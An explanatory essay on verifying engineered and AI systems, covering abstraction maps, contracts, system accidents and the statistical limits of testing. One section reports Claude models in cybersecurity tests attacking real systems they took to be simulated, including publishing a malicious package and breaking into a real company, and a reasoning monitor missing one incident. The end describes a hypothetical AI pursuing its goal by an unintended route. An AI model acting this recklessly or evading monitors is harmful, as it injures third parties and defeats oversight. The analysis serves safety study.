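# Verifying complex AI systems at high and low levels of abstraction

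## Levels of description and what it means to verify a system

Verification means establishing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must do and under which conditions. Engineers sometimes verify systems by proof, but more often by testing or inspection. For a large system, they can check the parts one at a time or run the whole system and observe its behavior. These checks yield different kinds of evidence, and neither can simply replace the other. Choosing between them is harder for AI systems built on neural networks, because nobody wrote specifications for the parts.

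Validation is the separate job of finding out whether the specification was right. In its systems engineering handbook, NASA writes that verification answers "Was the end product realized right?" and validation answers "Was the right end product realized?" To verify a product, engineers check it against the agreed requirements under controlled conditions. They may test it, calculate its performance from a model, have someone demonstrate it (a pilot reaches for every control in a cockpit mock-up), or inspect it, for example to confirm that an arming pin has a red flag marked "Remove Before Flight". To validate it, they try it with typical users in realistic conditions to see whether it serves its purpose. A thermostat that holds a room at 30 degrees, as specified, passes verification but fails validation if the occupants wanted 20.

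### Components, faults and failures

A component is a part with a defined interface, the boundary across which it exchanges signals, forces or data with other things. A system is the whole that these parts make up, together with the surroundings it works in. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes more sharply between a system and its environment. It adds that each component is itself a system of components, until no further structure can be seen or is of interest. "Component" is therefore a relative term, since a jet engine is a component to an airline but a system of thousands of components to its manufacturer.

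The same paper distinguishes three things that people often call "a bug". A fault is a defect, such as a broken wire or a wrong line of code. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces. A failure is a visible departure from correct behavior at the boundary where users receive the result. A latent fault is present but has not yet caused a visible failure. This may be because no input has activated it (Avižienis and colleagues then call it "dormant"), or because the errors it produced disappeared before causing a failure, as when a program overwrites a bad value before using it. When a component fails, its failure counts as a fault in the system that contains it, where it can cause further errors and failures.

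Specifications can contain faults too. A system may do exactly what its specification requires and still fail its users, because the people who wrote the specification left something out.

### An adder described twice

A level of abstraction is the amount of detail at which someone describes a system. Low-level descriptions cover mechanisms, such as gates, lines of code or the numbers inside a neural network, while high-level descriptions cover functions and behavior. A high-level description can still be precise. Dijkstra argued in his 1972 lecture *The Humble Programmer* that the purpose of abstracting is to create "a new semantic level in which one can be absolutely precise". A single object at one level is made of parts at the level below, so people understand walls in terms of bricks, and bricks in terms of crystals. Computers have an unusually large number of these levels. A program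 may run for hours on steps that each take less than a microsecond, a ratio of ten billion or more, and Dijkstra knew of no other technology that covered such a range.

A small circuit can show how two levels fit together. In *Ripple-carry Adder*, Cafiero (2025) builds one that adds two four-bit binary numbers (whole numbers from 0 to 15). It is made of logic gates, which take signals standing for 0 or 1 and return another such signal. An AND gate returns 1 when both inputs are 1, an OR gate when at least one is, and an XOR gate when exactly one is. To add two single bits, an XOR gate gives the sum digit and an AND gate gives the carry. This "half adder" has no input for a carry from the column to its right, so Cafiero joins two half adders and an OR gate into a "full adder", which takes two bits and an incoming carry and returns a sum bit and an outgoing carry. Four full adders in a row,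 each passing its carry to the next, make the four-bit adder. The last carry goes into a separate field labeled "overflow".

When a four-bit adder circuit receives 5 and 3, in binary 0101 and 0011, the rightmost column adds 1 and 1, leaving 0 and carrying 1. The next two columns also leave 0 and carry 1. The fourth column receives the last carry, so the sum is 1000, which is 8. This circuit can be described at a low level by listing every gate and wire, or at a high level as adding two numbers.

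Now suppose the circuit has a fault, a broken wire that holds the carry into the third column at 0. For 160 of the 256 possible pairs of inputs, that carry should be 0 anyway, so the circuit returns the correct sum. When the inputs are 5 and 3, the carry should be 1. The third column receives 0, which is the error, and the circuit returns 4 instead of 8, which is the failure. A program that only checks whether a sum is odd or even reads just the lowest bit, so this fault would never make it fail.

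### When the high-level description is faithful

To claim that a chip's gates add numbers, we need a rule, called the abstraction map, that translates each low-level state into a high-level state. Designers choose to read a high voltage as 1 and a low voltage as 0, and then to read a row of bits as a number.

Horsman, Stepney and colleagues (2013), in *When does a physical system compute?*, give the test that such a description has to pass. Start from some setting of the circuit. Let the gates run and translate the result into a number. Then go back to the start, translate the inputs into numbers and add them on paper. If both routes end at the same number, the description is faithful for that input. Write *s* for the low-level state, *G* for the running of the gates, *τ* for the abstraction map and *H* for the high-level operation, here addition. The condition is

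*τ*(*G*(*s*)) = *H*(*τ*(*s*))

and mathematicians say that the diagram of the two routes "commutes".

For 5 and 3, running the circuit and translating its output into a number gives the same result as translating the inputs into numbers and adding them. The results differ for 9 and 8, or 1001 and 1000. The fourth column adds 1 and 1, leaves 0 and sends its carry to the overflow field, so the sum bits read 0001, which translates to 1. The correct sum is 17, which does not fit in four bits. The same thing happens for every pair whose sum exceeds 15, which is 120 of the 256 pairs. The circuit therefore adds two numbers correctly only when their sum is at most 15, but inspecting the gates one by one would not uncover a fault, because each gate works correctly.

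One remedy is to keep the description and state the domain on which it holds. Another is to change the high-level operation to addition modulo 16, in which numbers wrap round after 15 as the hours on a clock do after 12. That description holds for all 256 pairs. A third is to change the abstraction map so that it counts the overflow field as 16. Then 9 + 8 gives 17, and ordinary addition holds for every pair. The gates are identical in all three cases. The specification determines whether 1 is a correct answer to 9 + 8. Whether the specification should allow that answer is a matter for validation, since wraparound is acceptable in a clock but not in a bank.

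A claim of faithfulness is informative only if the choice of map is restricted in advance, because otherwise the map itself may do the computation. Take a box that stores 9 and 8 in two registers and does nothing else. An observer who reads its state as "the sum of whatever the registers hold" could claim that the box adds, but the observer did the adding. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved something similar for neural networks. Under fairly weak assumptions, every network matches every algorithm if maps can be arbitrarily complex. They also achieved perfect scores on a standard measure of the match with language models whose weights were random.

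Outside digital circuits, the two routes rarely agree exactly. Horsman and colleagues accept results that differ by less than a small amount *ε*, chosen to suit the purpose. A student measuring a well-studied device for an assignment can accept a larger difference than a team testing whether it has found the Higgs boson. *When does a control system compute?* (2026) keeps this tolerance in its definition of a faithful representation.

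Untested inputs are a bigger worry. A four-bit adder has only 256 pairs of inputs, so engineers can test them all. A 64-bit adder has 2^128 pairs, about 3 × 10^38, which is too many to test. Engineers trust the larger circuit because of its structure. It is a chain of full adders, each with only eight possible combinations of inputs. Engineers can check all eight and then prove formally that a chain of correct full adders adds correctly. The adder is much easier to verify because its designers built it from parts that can be checked separately.

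### The levels of an AI system

An AI system has many more levels than an adder. The table runs from the bottom up.

| Level | What it consists of | What people can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that do huge amounts of arithmetic in parallel | The circuit design, if the manufacturer shares it; the results of test calculations |
| Numerical code | Compilers and libraries that turn the network's mathematics into chip instructions | Source code, precision settings, agreement with a slower reference calculation |
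| Training code and data | The program that adjusts the network, and the material it learns from | All of the code; samples of the data, which is too large for anyone to read through |
| Weights | The numbers, often billions of them, that training leaves behind | Every number exactly, but not what it is for |
| Features and circuits | Patterns of internal activity that stand for something; groups of connected parts that compute something | Whatever researchers have managed to find so far |
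| Behavior of the model | The outputs it gives for particular inputs | The response to any input someone tries |
| Deployed product | The model with its standing instructions, tools, users and operators | Settings, logs and complaints, within the limits of users' privacy |

The ordering is a little loose, because training code and data describe how the weights were produced, whereas the other rows describe one running system at different levels of detail.

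Faults at different levels of a system can lead users to make the same complaint, that the model has got worse. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's AI model Claude began to report poor answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to the infrastructure that runs the model. Some requests went to servers configured for much longer inputs. A misconfiguration occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A compiler bug made a fast routine for finding the most probable next words return wrong ones. Anthropic's own evaluations of Claude's behavior missed the problem.

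The following spring, the problem was at the top level of the table. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) attributes complaints about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, to three product changes that did not affect the weights. One was an instruction, added on April 16, to make the model less wordy. Combined with other changes to the standing instructions, it made the code worse, and Anthropic withdrew it four days later. In both episodes, a perfect inspection of the weights would have found nothing wrong with the model, even though the users' complaints were justified.

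AI systems differ from ordinary engineered systems in that nobody writes their weights. A training program starts from more or less random numbers, measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, adjusts the weights slightly to narrow the gap, and repeats this an enormous number of times. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, repeats the researcher Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". He compares developers to gardeners. They choose the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, as a gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis, and the working mechanisms emerge from these choices. An engineer can call a logic gate broken because its designer meant it to compute AND. No designer decided what each part of a trained network should do, down to the individual weight, so there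 is no specification to check the part against.

Researchers have better access to neural networks than scientists in almost any other field have to what they study. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that in one sense researchers already know all the low-level causal facts about a network. They can also measure and change its internal values with perfect precision, which nobody can do with the weather, a brain or an economy. But they lack a faithful description at a level that people can follow. Interpretability, the study of how a trained network computes its outputs, is the search for such descriptions. In an example from Amodei, when someone asks a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas triggers a feature for Texas, which together with "capital" triggers Austin. Researchers test accounts like this by swapping internal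 states between runs. Coverage is thin, though. By the time Amodei wrote, Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million features in one mid-sized model, but he thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more.

### Three open questions

NASA verifies some requirements on single components because nobody could check them in a larger assembly. It also wants a final test of as much of the complete system as possible, but that test doesn't cover the connections inside each unit. It takes a further argument to conclude that a system works because its components do, or that its components work because the system does. For example, the adder gave the wrong output, 1, even though all its gates worked.

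An engineer cannot identify the cause of a fault from its failure rate alone. A wrong sum that turns up once in a million runs may come from a passing disturbance, or from a broken carry wire in a machine that has so far handled mostly small numbers. The broken wire would spoil more than a third of the answers if the inputs were spread evenly over all 256 pairs.

A finding about one system does not necessarily hold for another. NASA requires engineers to verify a reused product for the system it is going into, and says they should not rely on its "pedigree" from the old one. When an AI developer replaces a model, the new model has different weights, so a circuit found in the old model may not exist in the new one.

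## When correct parts make a correct whole

The Space Shuttle's three main engines worked properly on the flight that destroyed *Challenger* in January 1986. The physicist Richard Feynman still examined them in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the accident commission's report, to see whether the weaknesses behind the booster rocket's failure were also present in the rest of NASA. He found many faults in the engines, and thought the order in which engineers had built and tested them made those faults hard to find and fix.

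### Building from the parts up

Designers of aircraft engines usually begin by testing materials, such as the metal for the turbine blades, in a test rig to find out what they can withstand. Then they design and test larger parts, such as bearings, one at a time, and correct each before going on. They build and test the complete engine last. Testing one part costs fairly little, and by the time the engine runs, the designers have fixed most of the serious problems. If something still breaks, they know enough about the limits of each part to trace the cause.

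Feynman called this bottom-up design. The Shuttle engine was designed top-down, meaning its designers put the whole thing together at once, with relatively little study of the materials and components beforehand. When cracks appeared in the turbine blades of the high-pressure oxygen pump, there were many possible causes, including flaws in the metal, weakening by the oxygen, the heat of starting and stopping, and vibration, perhaps only at certain speeds. Running complete engines to find the cause was extremely expensive, because a test could destroy the engine. Even if engineers knew the cause, a change as simple as a new shape for the turbine housing could force them to redesign the entire engine.

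NASA wanted the engines to last 55 missions, or 27,000 seconds of running. But mechanics had to replace the high-pressure oxygen pump after the equivalent of five or six missions and the fuel pump after three or four, though Feynman allowed that NASA might since have fixed the fuel pump. The engines failed seriously perhaps 16 times in about 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half of that time. Engineers reduced the failure rate partly by building special rigs to study particular flaws, a kind of testing that bottom-up designers do at the start.

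This was not a controlled comparison. The engine had a higher thrust-to-weight ratio than any before it, and engineers working at the limit of past experience might have had trouble whatever order they chose. Feynman makes a stronger case about how expensive faults are to find and repair than about how many each method produces.

The repairs also made it unclear what counted as "the engine". NASA had adopted a rule from civil aviation that two sample engines had to run without failure for twice the time to be certified. Mechanics replaced major parts so often that no engine stayed the same for long, and NASA ended up applying the rule to pumps and other components instead.

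Feynman thought much better of the Shuttle's flight software, which had more than 250,000 lines. Its programmers checked each new line, then each module, then larger and larger combinations until they had checked the complete system. A separate group with an adversarial attitude then tested the finished product as if it were a customer. An error found this late counted as very serious, and the programmers studied how it had arisen so that they could avoid others like it. The verification tests had found only about six such errors, though that count excludes any that nobody caught.

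Managers had suggested cutting back these expensive tests, since the software had been in use for years. Feynman objected that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors by subtly affecting another part. Programmers who checked only the part they had changed would miss such errors.

### Why good parts are not enough

Suppose a system has 1,000 parts that fail independently, and each works correctly with probability 0.999. The probability that all of them work is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.37. To raise it to 0.99, engineers would have to reduce each part's failure rate from one in 1,000 uses to about one in 100,000.

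In practice, parts often don't meet their requirements. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that the Space Shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could contribute to its loss, and that at any given time NASA had granted over 3,000 waivers. These waivers allowed flights despite potential problems that engineers had not fully resolved.

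Redundant parts can make a system more reliable. If three computers vote and each is wrong independently once in 1,000 times, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. The Space Shuttle had four main computers that compared their results for this reason. But all four ran the same algorithm on the same inputs, so a fault in the program would have produced the same wrong answer on each, and comparing the results would not have revealed it. Redundant parts and safety devices can also cause accidents. Designers added zirconium to the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan as a safety feature. In 1966 a piece of it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

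Even when every part works, the parts may not work together. A thousand parts make 499,500 pairs. An engineer who spent one minute on each pair would need almost a year without a break to check them all, and more than 300 years to check all the groups of three. In a well-designed system, most of these combinations don't matter because most parts can't directly affect each other. If each of the thousand parts passes a signal only to the next, as the full adders in a long adder do, the engineer has only 999 connections to check.

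### Does understanding carry upward?

Engineers can know every part of a machine and how the parts connect without understanding the machine as a whole. Trained neural networks are the clearest case. An engineer can know how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor and memory, how a compiler turns a program into instructions for that processor, and how to write the program that trains a network. Even with all this knowledge, the engineer still can't explain how the trained network arrives at its answers.

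A single counterexample is enough for that conclusion, but the conclusion is modest. An engineer can use an understanding of the gates in the four-bit adder to understand the full adders, and then the whole circuit. With the network, the engineer doesn't know the levels in between, which are the features and circuits that training produced. Nobody seriously proposes to make AI safe by studying transistors, but some people do propose to divide a network among thousands of researchers, each of whom would explain one circuit. If they succeeded, somebody would still have to work out what the circuits do together, and that might be the hardest part of the job.

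The same reasoning applies to safety. A transistor is a tool with no goals, but AI agents, which choose their own actions in pursuit of a goal, run on transistors. An agent can therefore be built entirely from parts that are not agents. An inspector could watch every logic gate in a computer and confirm that each one worked correctly while the program was stealing passwords.

Alignment, meaning that an AI system acts as people intend, is less clear-cut. A group of aligned agents might well be aligned as a whole if each could foresee the combined effect of everyone's actions, because they would all avoid a bad result. Agents that see only a small piece of the work can't foresee that effect. Large organizations of well-meaning people regularly do things that none of their members wanted. This is a problem for proposals to make AI safe by splitting a difficult task into steps so small that a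 person can check each one.

When people design a huge system to be understandable, they can collectively use their understanding of its parts to understand the whole. The Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, has tens of millions of lines of code, and programmers can still find their way around it and change it. That doesn't mean they understand it well enough to rule out serious faults, and they regularly find new ones. Nobody designed the inside of a trained network to be readable. Developers could perhaps build AI systems out of understandable pieces instead, but an equally capable system that nobody understands may be much easier to build.

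Whether correct parts make a correct whole depends heavily on the interfaces between them. A full adder can affect its neighbor only through one carry bit, which leaves little room for unexpected interactions. Natural language is a much looser interface, though some people hope it can do the same job between people or AI agents who divide up a task. A client and a builder may agree on what every word means, and the client may still fail to convey what the house should be like. Finding an interface that divides a problem cleanly is hard, and it is often most of the work of solving the problem.

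The best argument for studying small parts is that low-level knowledge helps people form the right high-level concepts. Once engineers know that a group of transistors computes AND, they can ignore the voltages and think about gates, and later ignore the gates and think about memory. Researchers who study circuits in neural networks hope to work up to higher-level concepts in the same way. However, the designers of the adder knew in advance that it was supposed to add. Researchers looking at a trained network have to discover what the high-level concepts are, and knowledge of the lower level may not suggest them, just as knowing how neurons fire doesn't help much in predicting what a person will say.

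### Contracts between components

A contract makes an interface precise enough to reason about. It consists of an assumption *A* about a component's surroundings and a guarantee *G* about its behavior, and it states that *A* implies *G*. Assume-guarantee reasoning is the method of deriving a property of the whole system from the contracts of its components. In its simplest form, for two components in a row, the rule is:

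if *A* ⇒ *G*₁ and *G*₁ ⇒ *G*₂, then *A* ⇒ *G*₂

The first component delivers *G*₁ as long as *A* holds. The second takes *G*₁ as its assumption and delivers *G*₂.

Suppose a car's automatic emergency brake consists of a distance sensor and a controller. The car must brake fully whenever the vehicle ahead is 20 meters away or closer. Under the sensor's contract, its reading in clear air (*A*) is within 2 meters of the true distance (*G*₁). The controller brakes fully at any reading of 22 meters or less. If the true distance is at most 20 meters, the reading is at most 22, and the car brakes fully (*G*₂). An engineer can establish this for every distance without a test drive.

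Now suppose a supplier replaces the sensor with one that is accurate to within 3 meters. The new sensor meets its own contract and the controller is unchanged, but at a true distance of 20 meters the reading could be 23 and the car might not brake. Testing the two components separately would reveal no fault. An engineer who compared the contracts would see that the sensor no longer guarantees what the controller assumes.

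A contract guarantees nothing when its assumption is false. The sensor's contract assumes clear air, so in heavy snow the sensor can report any distance without violating it. The car can therefore crash even though every component satisfies its contract. Someone has to establish separately that the air is clear, or decide what the car should do when it isn't.

Combining guarantees takes extra care when components form a loop. Suppose two components each take the other's output as input, and each is guaranteed to output 0 if it receives 0. These guarantees don't ensure that both will always output 0. If both output 1 forever, both guarantees hold, because neither component ever receives a 0. The guarantees are enough if both components start at 0 and each output depends only on the input from the step before. Both then output 0 in the second step because they did in the first, and so on. A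 braking car contains a feedback loop like this, since braking changes the distance that the sensor measures next.

### An accident in which every part worked

Safety engineers traditionally blamed accidents on broken components, and tried to prevent them by making components more reliable or planning for their failure. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, argues that this approach worked for relatively simple electromechanical systems but no longer works for complex ones, especially those with software. Her earlier lecture notes, *Software System Safety* (Leveson, 2004), distinguish accidents caused by component failure from "system accidents", which arise from interactions among components that may all be working. On this view, safety is a property of the whole system. The trade magazine Control quotes her as saying that accidents increasingly occur "even though nothing failed".

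NASA probably lost Mars Polar Lander this way in December 1999, when it disappeared as it arrived at Mars. The lander was supposed to descend on a parachute, then on its engines, and to shut the engines down on touching the ground. Each of its three legs had a magnetic sensor to detect the touchdown. According to SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*, investigators found from tests of similar hardware that the sensors could give a brief false signal as the legs unfolded, while the lander was still on its parachute. The software accepted a signal as a touchdown if it lasted for two consecutive readings, so it most likely shut the engines down too early. No flight data confirm this, and the investigators could not rule out other causes.

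If the investigators were right about the loss of Mars Polar Lander, the sensors behaved as expected and the software followed its specification, but the specification was faulty. NASA's *Probable Scenario for Mars Polar Lander Mission Loss (1998)* (2001) explains that engineers knew about the sensors' false signals, but neither the software requirements nor any test plan called for a check that the lander would ignore them. Engineers also did not repeat the full leg deployment test after correcting the wiring. In contract terms, the software assumed that a signal lasting two readings meant ground contact, which the sensors did not guarantee.

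Leveson's remedy is to work down from the hazards of the whole system. Analysts list the control actions that could be dangerous, then ask what could cause each one. For the lander, one such action is shutting down the engines before touchdown. Asking what could make the software do that leads fairly quickly to the touchdown sensors, and then to everything that might trigger them. The right question is easier to choose in hindsight, however. Leveson reports that the method has proved more effective and cheaper than older techniques, but she is assessing a method she developed.

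The sociologist Charles Perrow took a more pessimistic view, arguing that accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. In such systems, components can interact in ways nobody planned or expected, and a change in one part quickly affects many others. Dulac and colleagues accept that these features are dangerous but reply that engineers can often design them out. Air traffic control, for example, divides the sky into sectors and strictly limits how one sector hands an aircraft to the next. It also keeps aircraft well apart, which gives controllers time to correct a mistake. This spacing reduces efficiency, because the same airspace could hold more aircraft if they flew closer together. Engineers can't decide on their own how much efficiency to give up for safety.

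### Combining proofs, tests and assumptions

Contracts are harder to establish for a component that learned its behavior from data. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that lets engineers avoid depending on such a component where possible and test it otherwise. Engineers divide a system into components and write a contract for each. They can then prove the contract, with the proof checker Lean confirming every step; run simulations, which give a lower bound on the probability that the contract holds; or assume it, for example because a manufacturer guarantees it.

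The tool then calculates what the evidence supports for the system as a whole. If one contract holds with probability at least *p*₁ and another with probability at least *p*₂, both hold together with probability at least

*p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1

For 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 0.97. The rule is cautious because it allows for the two contracts never failing at the same time, and it doesn't assume that their failures are independent. But the bound weakens with every contract added, and for 1,000 parts at 0.999 each it drops to zero.

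Their main example is an emergency brake with three distance sensors. The radar's maker guarantees its accuracy if the car ahead is wide enough, and the laser's maker does so if there is no rain or snow in the air. The camera relies on machine learning and comes with no guarantee. The system uses the median of the three readings. When the conditions for both radar and laser hold, their readings are close to the true distance, so the median must be close too, whatever the camera's reading. Nobody has to understand the learned component in those conditions.

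Those conditions covered 35% of the simulated situations, so Vin and colleagues could spend all their testing on the other 65%. After eight hours, they could guarantee that the car would keep its distance with probability at least 94.59%, compared with 91.55% when they tested the system as one piece for the same time. Their method passed 91.55% within 15 minutes. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, 53% of situations needed no testing, and the guarantees were 99.81% with their method and 99.61% with whole-system testing.

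| | Emergency brake | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Situations that needed no simulation | 35% | 53% |
| Guarantee after 8 hours, system tested as one piece | 91.55% | 99.61% |
| Guarantee after 8 hours, with contracts | 94.59% | 99.81% |
| Reduction in the part not guaranteed | 36% | 51% |

The last row, calculated from the two above it, is close to the first, so the gain was about as large as the share of situations that the assumed guarantees removed from testing. If a manufacturer's guarantee is wrong, part of the gain disappears. Vin and colleagues also assumed that full braking would slow the car enough at least 99% of the time, and they simulated the sensors by adding errors to the true distance. They leave the difference between simulation and real roads to future work. A guarantee of 94.59% would be far too weak for a car on sale, but the comparison between the two methods is still informative.

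Contracts also reduce the work of re-verifying AI systems, which developers often retrain. When one component changes, engineers need to renew only the evidence that depended on it, whereas they would have to repeat every test of the system as a whole. The traditional objection is that proofs take a lot of work to write, but this objection is weakening. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the brake proofs by hand, while Claude Code wrote proofs for the drone in a few minutes. Lean checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so this speed doesn't make the result less trustworthy.

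Choosing assumptions that will hold remains difficult. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, warn that a contract for a learned component mainly documents what engineers expect and under which conditions, and is not in itself a guarantee. They want such components to report when an assumption fails so that the rest of the system can respond.

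### A test environment that broke its contract

Anthropic discovered in July 2026 that an assumption behind some of its safety tests had been false for months. The tests measured how well its Claude models could hack. In the tests, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes, a model received a fictional scenario and had to break into another machine to retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had misunderstood each other without realizing it.

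The arrangement was a simple contract in which a model could attack anything it found without harming anyone, provided the environment was isolated. But some of the systems the models attacked were real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure. Claude Opus 4.7 broke into a company that happened to share its name with the fictional target. Anthropic found three such incidents among 141,006 test runs, and later a fourth that its first search had missed.

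In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. On that account, the environment had broken its side of the contract, and the models had reasonably trusted their instructions. Anthropic withdrew this diagnosis in September after a closer investigation. Researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from points in the recorded run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same outputs without the history of the run were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly, to different degrees. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed that the company was part of the exercise.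 When researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents, but the contract covered only the case in which isolation worked. A model that can act on the world needs a second contract for when isolation fails, requiring it to stop when there are good signs that its targets are real. Mythos 5 would have failed a test of that contract, but Anthropic had never run a test with such mixed signals about whether targets were real. In a later reconstruction, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. These rates are hard to interpret because the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true of the reconstruction.

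Other layers of protection depended on the same assumption. Anthropic runs these tests without the safeguards of its released models to measure what a model can do, and acknowledges that this is safe only if the environment is properly contained. When the isolation failed, those safeguards were already off. Anthropic also tried new monitoring programs on the records of the incidents. One kind, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor concluded from that reasoning that everything was simulated. Multiplying the failure rates of the model and the monitor, as if they were independent, would have badly underestimated the risk.

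## What testing the whole system can establish

Testing a complete system can reveal how its parts interact, even in ways nobody foresaw. Engineers use how often the system fails in these tests to estimate how often it will fail in use. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how many trials they run and how closely those trials resemble use.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a system fails on each trial with the same probability *p*, independently of the other trials. The probability that it gets through *n* trials without failing is

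(1 − *p*)^*n*

Testers who have just seen *n* clean trials don't know *p*, but they can rule out values that would have made such a record very unlikely, which by convention often means less than 5% likely. The largest value they can't rule out is the solution of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the solution is

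*p* ≈ 3/*n*

At 95% confidence, the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A system with a higher rate would get through *n* trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. The same arithmetic applies when engineers test whether a repair worked.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a billion times a day, that is 300,000 failures a day. Testers would need three billion clean trials to lower that limit to one failure a day. Sampling can also easily miss rare failures. Anthropic's first search found three attacks in 141,006 hacking tests, and a random sample of 10,000 of those tests would have had about a four in five chance of missing all three.

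People who plan to rely on a system may care less about an upper limit than about what will happen next. If they begin with no idea of *p* and treat every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *n* clean trials the probability that the next *m* will also be clean is

(*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1)

If a system has run for *n* hours without failing, and we know nothing else about it, it has roughly an even chance of running for another *n* hours without failing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, take a version of this rule from a 1993 paper by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini.

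### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Aviation regulators require catastrophic failures to be so unlikely that none is expected in the life of all aircraft of a given type. Bloomfield and Rushby translate this into about one failure in a billion hours. By the even-chance rule, testing would have to run one copy of the system for about 115,000 years without failure, or a thousand copies for more than a century.

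Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.1 million years on average to see a failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

Engineers had hoped to save time by extrapolating from the bugs they had already fixed. In an earlier experiment, one program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on less than 0.08% after its sixth. Butler and Finelli extended this trend and found that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. The 23rd would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take 45,000 to 680,000 years.

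Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output, in the hope that the versions would fail independently. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Testers also can't easily establish independence for more reliable programs. If each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely show no joint failures. Testers who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate more than 300-fold.

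Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program receives one input a month in use, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. Flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second, so this exception doesn't apply to them.

These results limit what testers can demonstrate, but very reliable software may still be possible. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that testing can't establish ultra-high reliability, and in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the levels that can be scientifically justified "relatively modest". Modest levels can still be useful. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing while recognizing that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.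 About 3,000 trials without a failure are enough to support a claim of at most one failure in a thousand, if the trials resemble actual use.

### When trials differ from use

That condition is hard to meet. Bloomfield and Rushby require testers to draw their trials at random from the operational profile, the mix of situations the system meets in use. The test equipment must reproduce the real surroundings, and the method for judging whether a trial succeeded must be correct. The future must also resemble the past, but software updates or a slow build-up of stored data can prevent this.

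A failure rate measured on one set of inputs may not hold for another. Suppose testers give the four-bit adder with the broken carry wire only multiples of 4. The last two binary digits of every input are then 0, so adding them never produces a carry into the third column, and the adder never makes a mistake. After 10,000 trials, the testers correctly conclude that it fails on fewer than 3 in 10,000 inputs of this kind. But users who add any two numbers from 0 to 15 get a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

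Judging the trials can be just as hard. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after missing the fourth attack in its first search, the company scanned about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. The scan found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. It supplied far more evidence than any planned test could, but the result depends on Claude recognizing an incident in the records it reviews.

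### The 2013 argument about context change

A context change is a difference between the conditions in which people check a system and those in which they use it. In October 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit working on the theory of safe AI, discussed its strategy with three outsiders. Two of them, Jacob Steinhardt (then a graduate student in computer science) and Dario Amodei (then a biophysicist), disagreed with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky about how far to trust a good record. MIRI published an edited transcript and a summary that all the participants had approved.

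Yudkowsky accepted that if 1,000 independent draws from the same barrel had gone well, the next had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing (the formula above gives 1 in 1,002). But a real-world trial that follows 10,000 simulated ones is a draw from a different barrel. He expected the difference to grow with an AI's abilities, because a superintelligent system could change many things that had stayed fixed in every earlier test.

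His example was an AI that aims to make people smile. At first it can only do so by making them happy, and its programmers see happy people 10,000 times in a row. Later it becomes able to produce smiling faces directly, and does that instead. The AI achieves its goal both before and after the change, but its programmers have misunderstood what the goal is.

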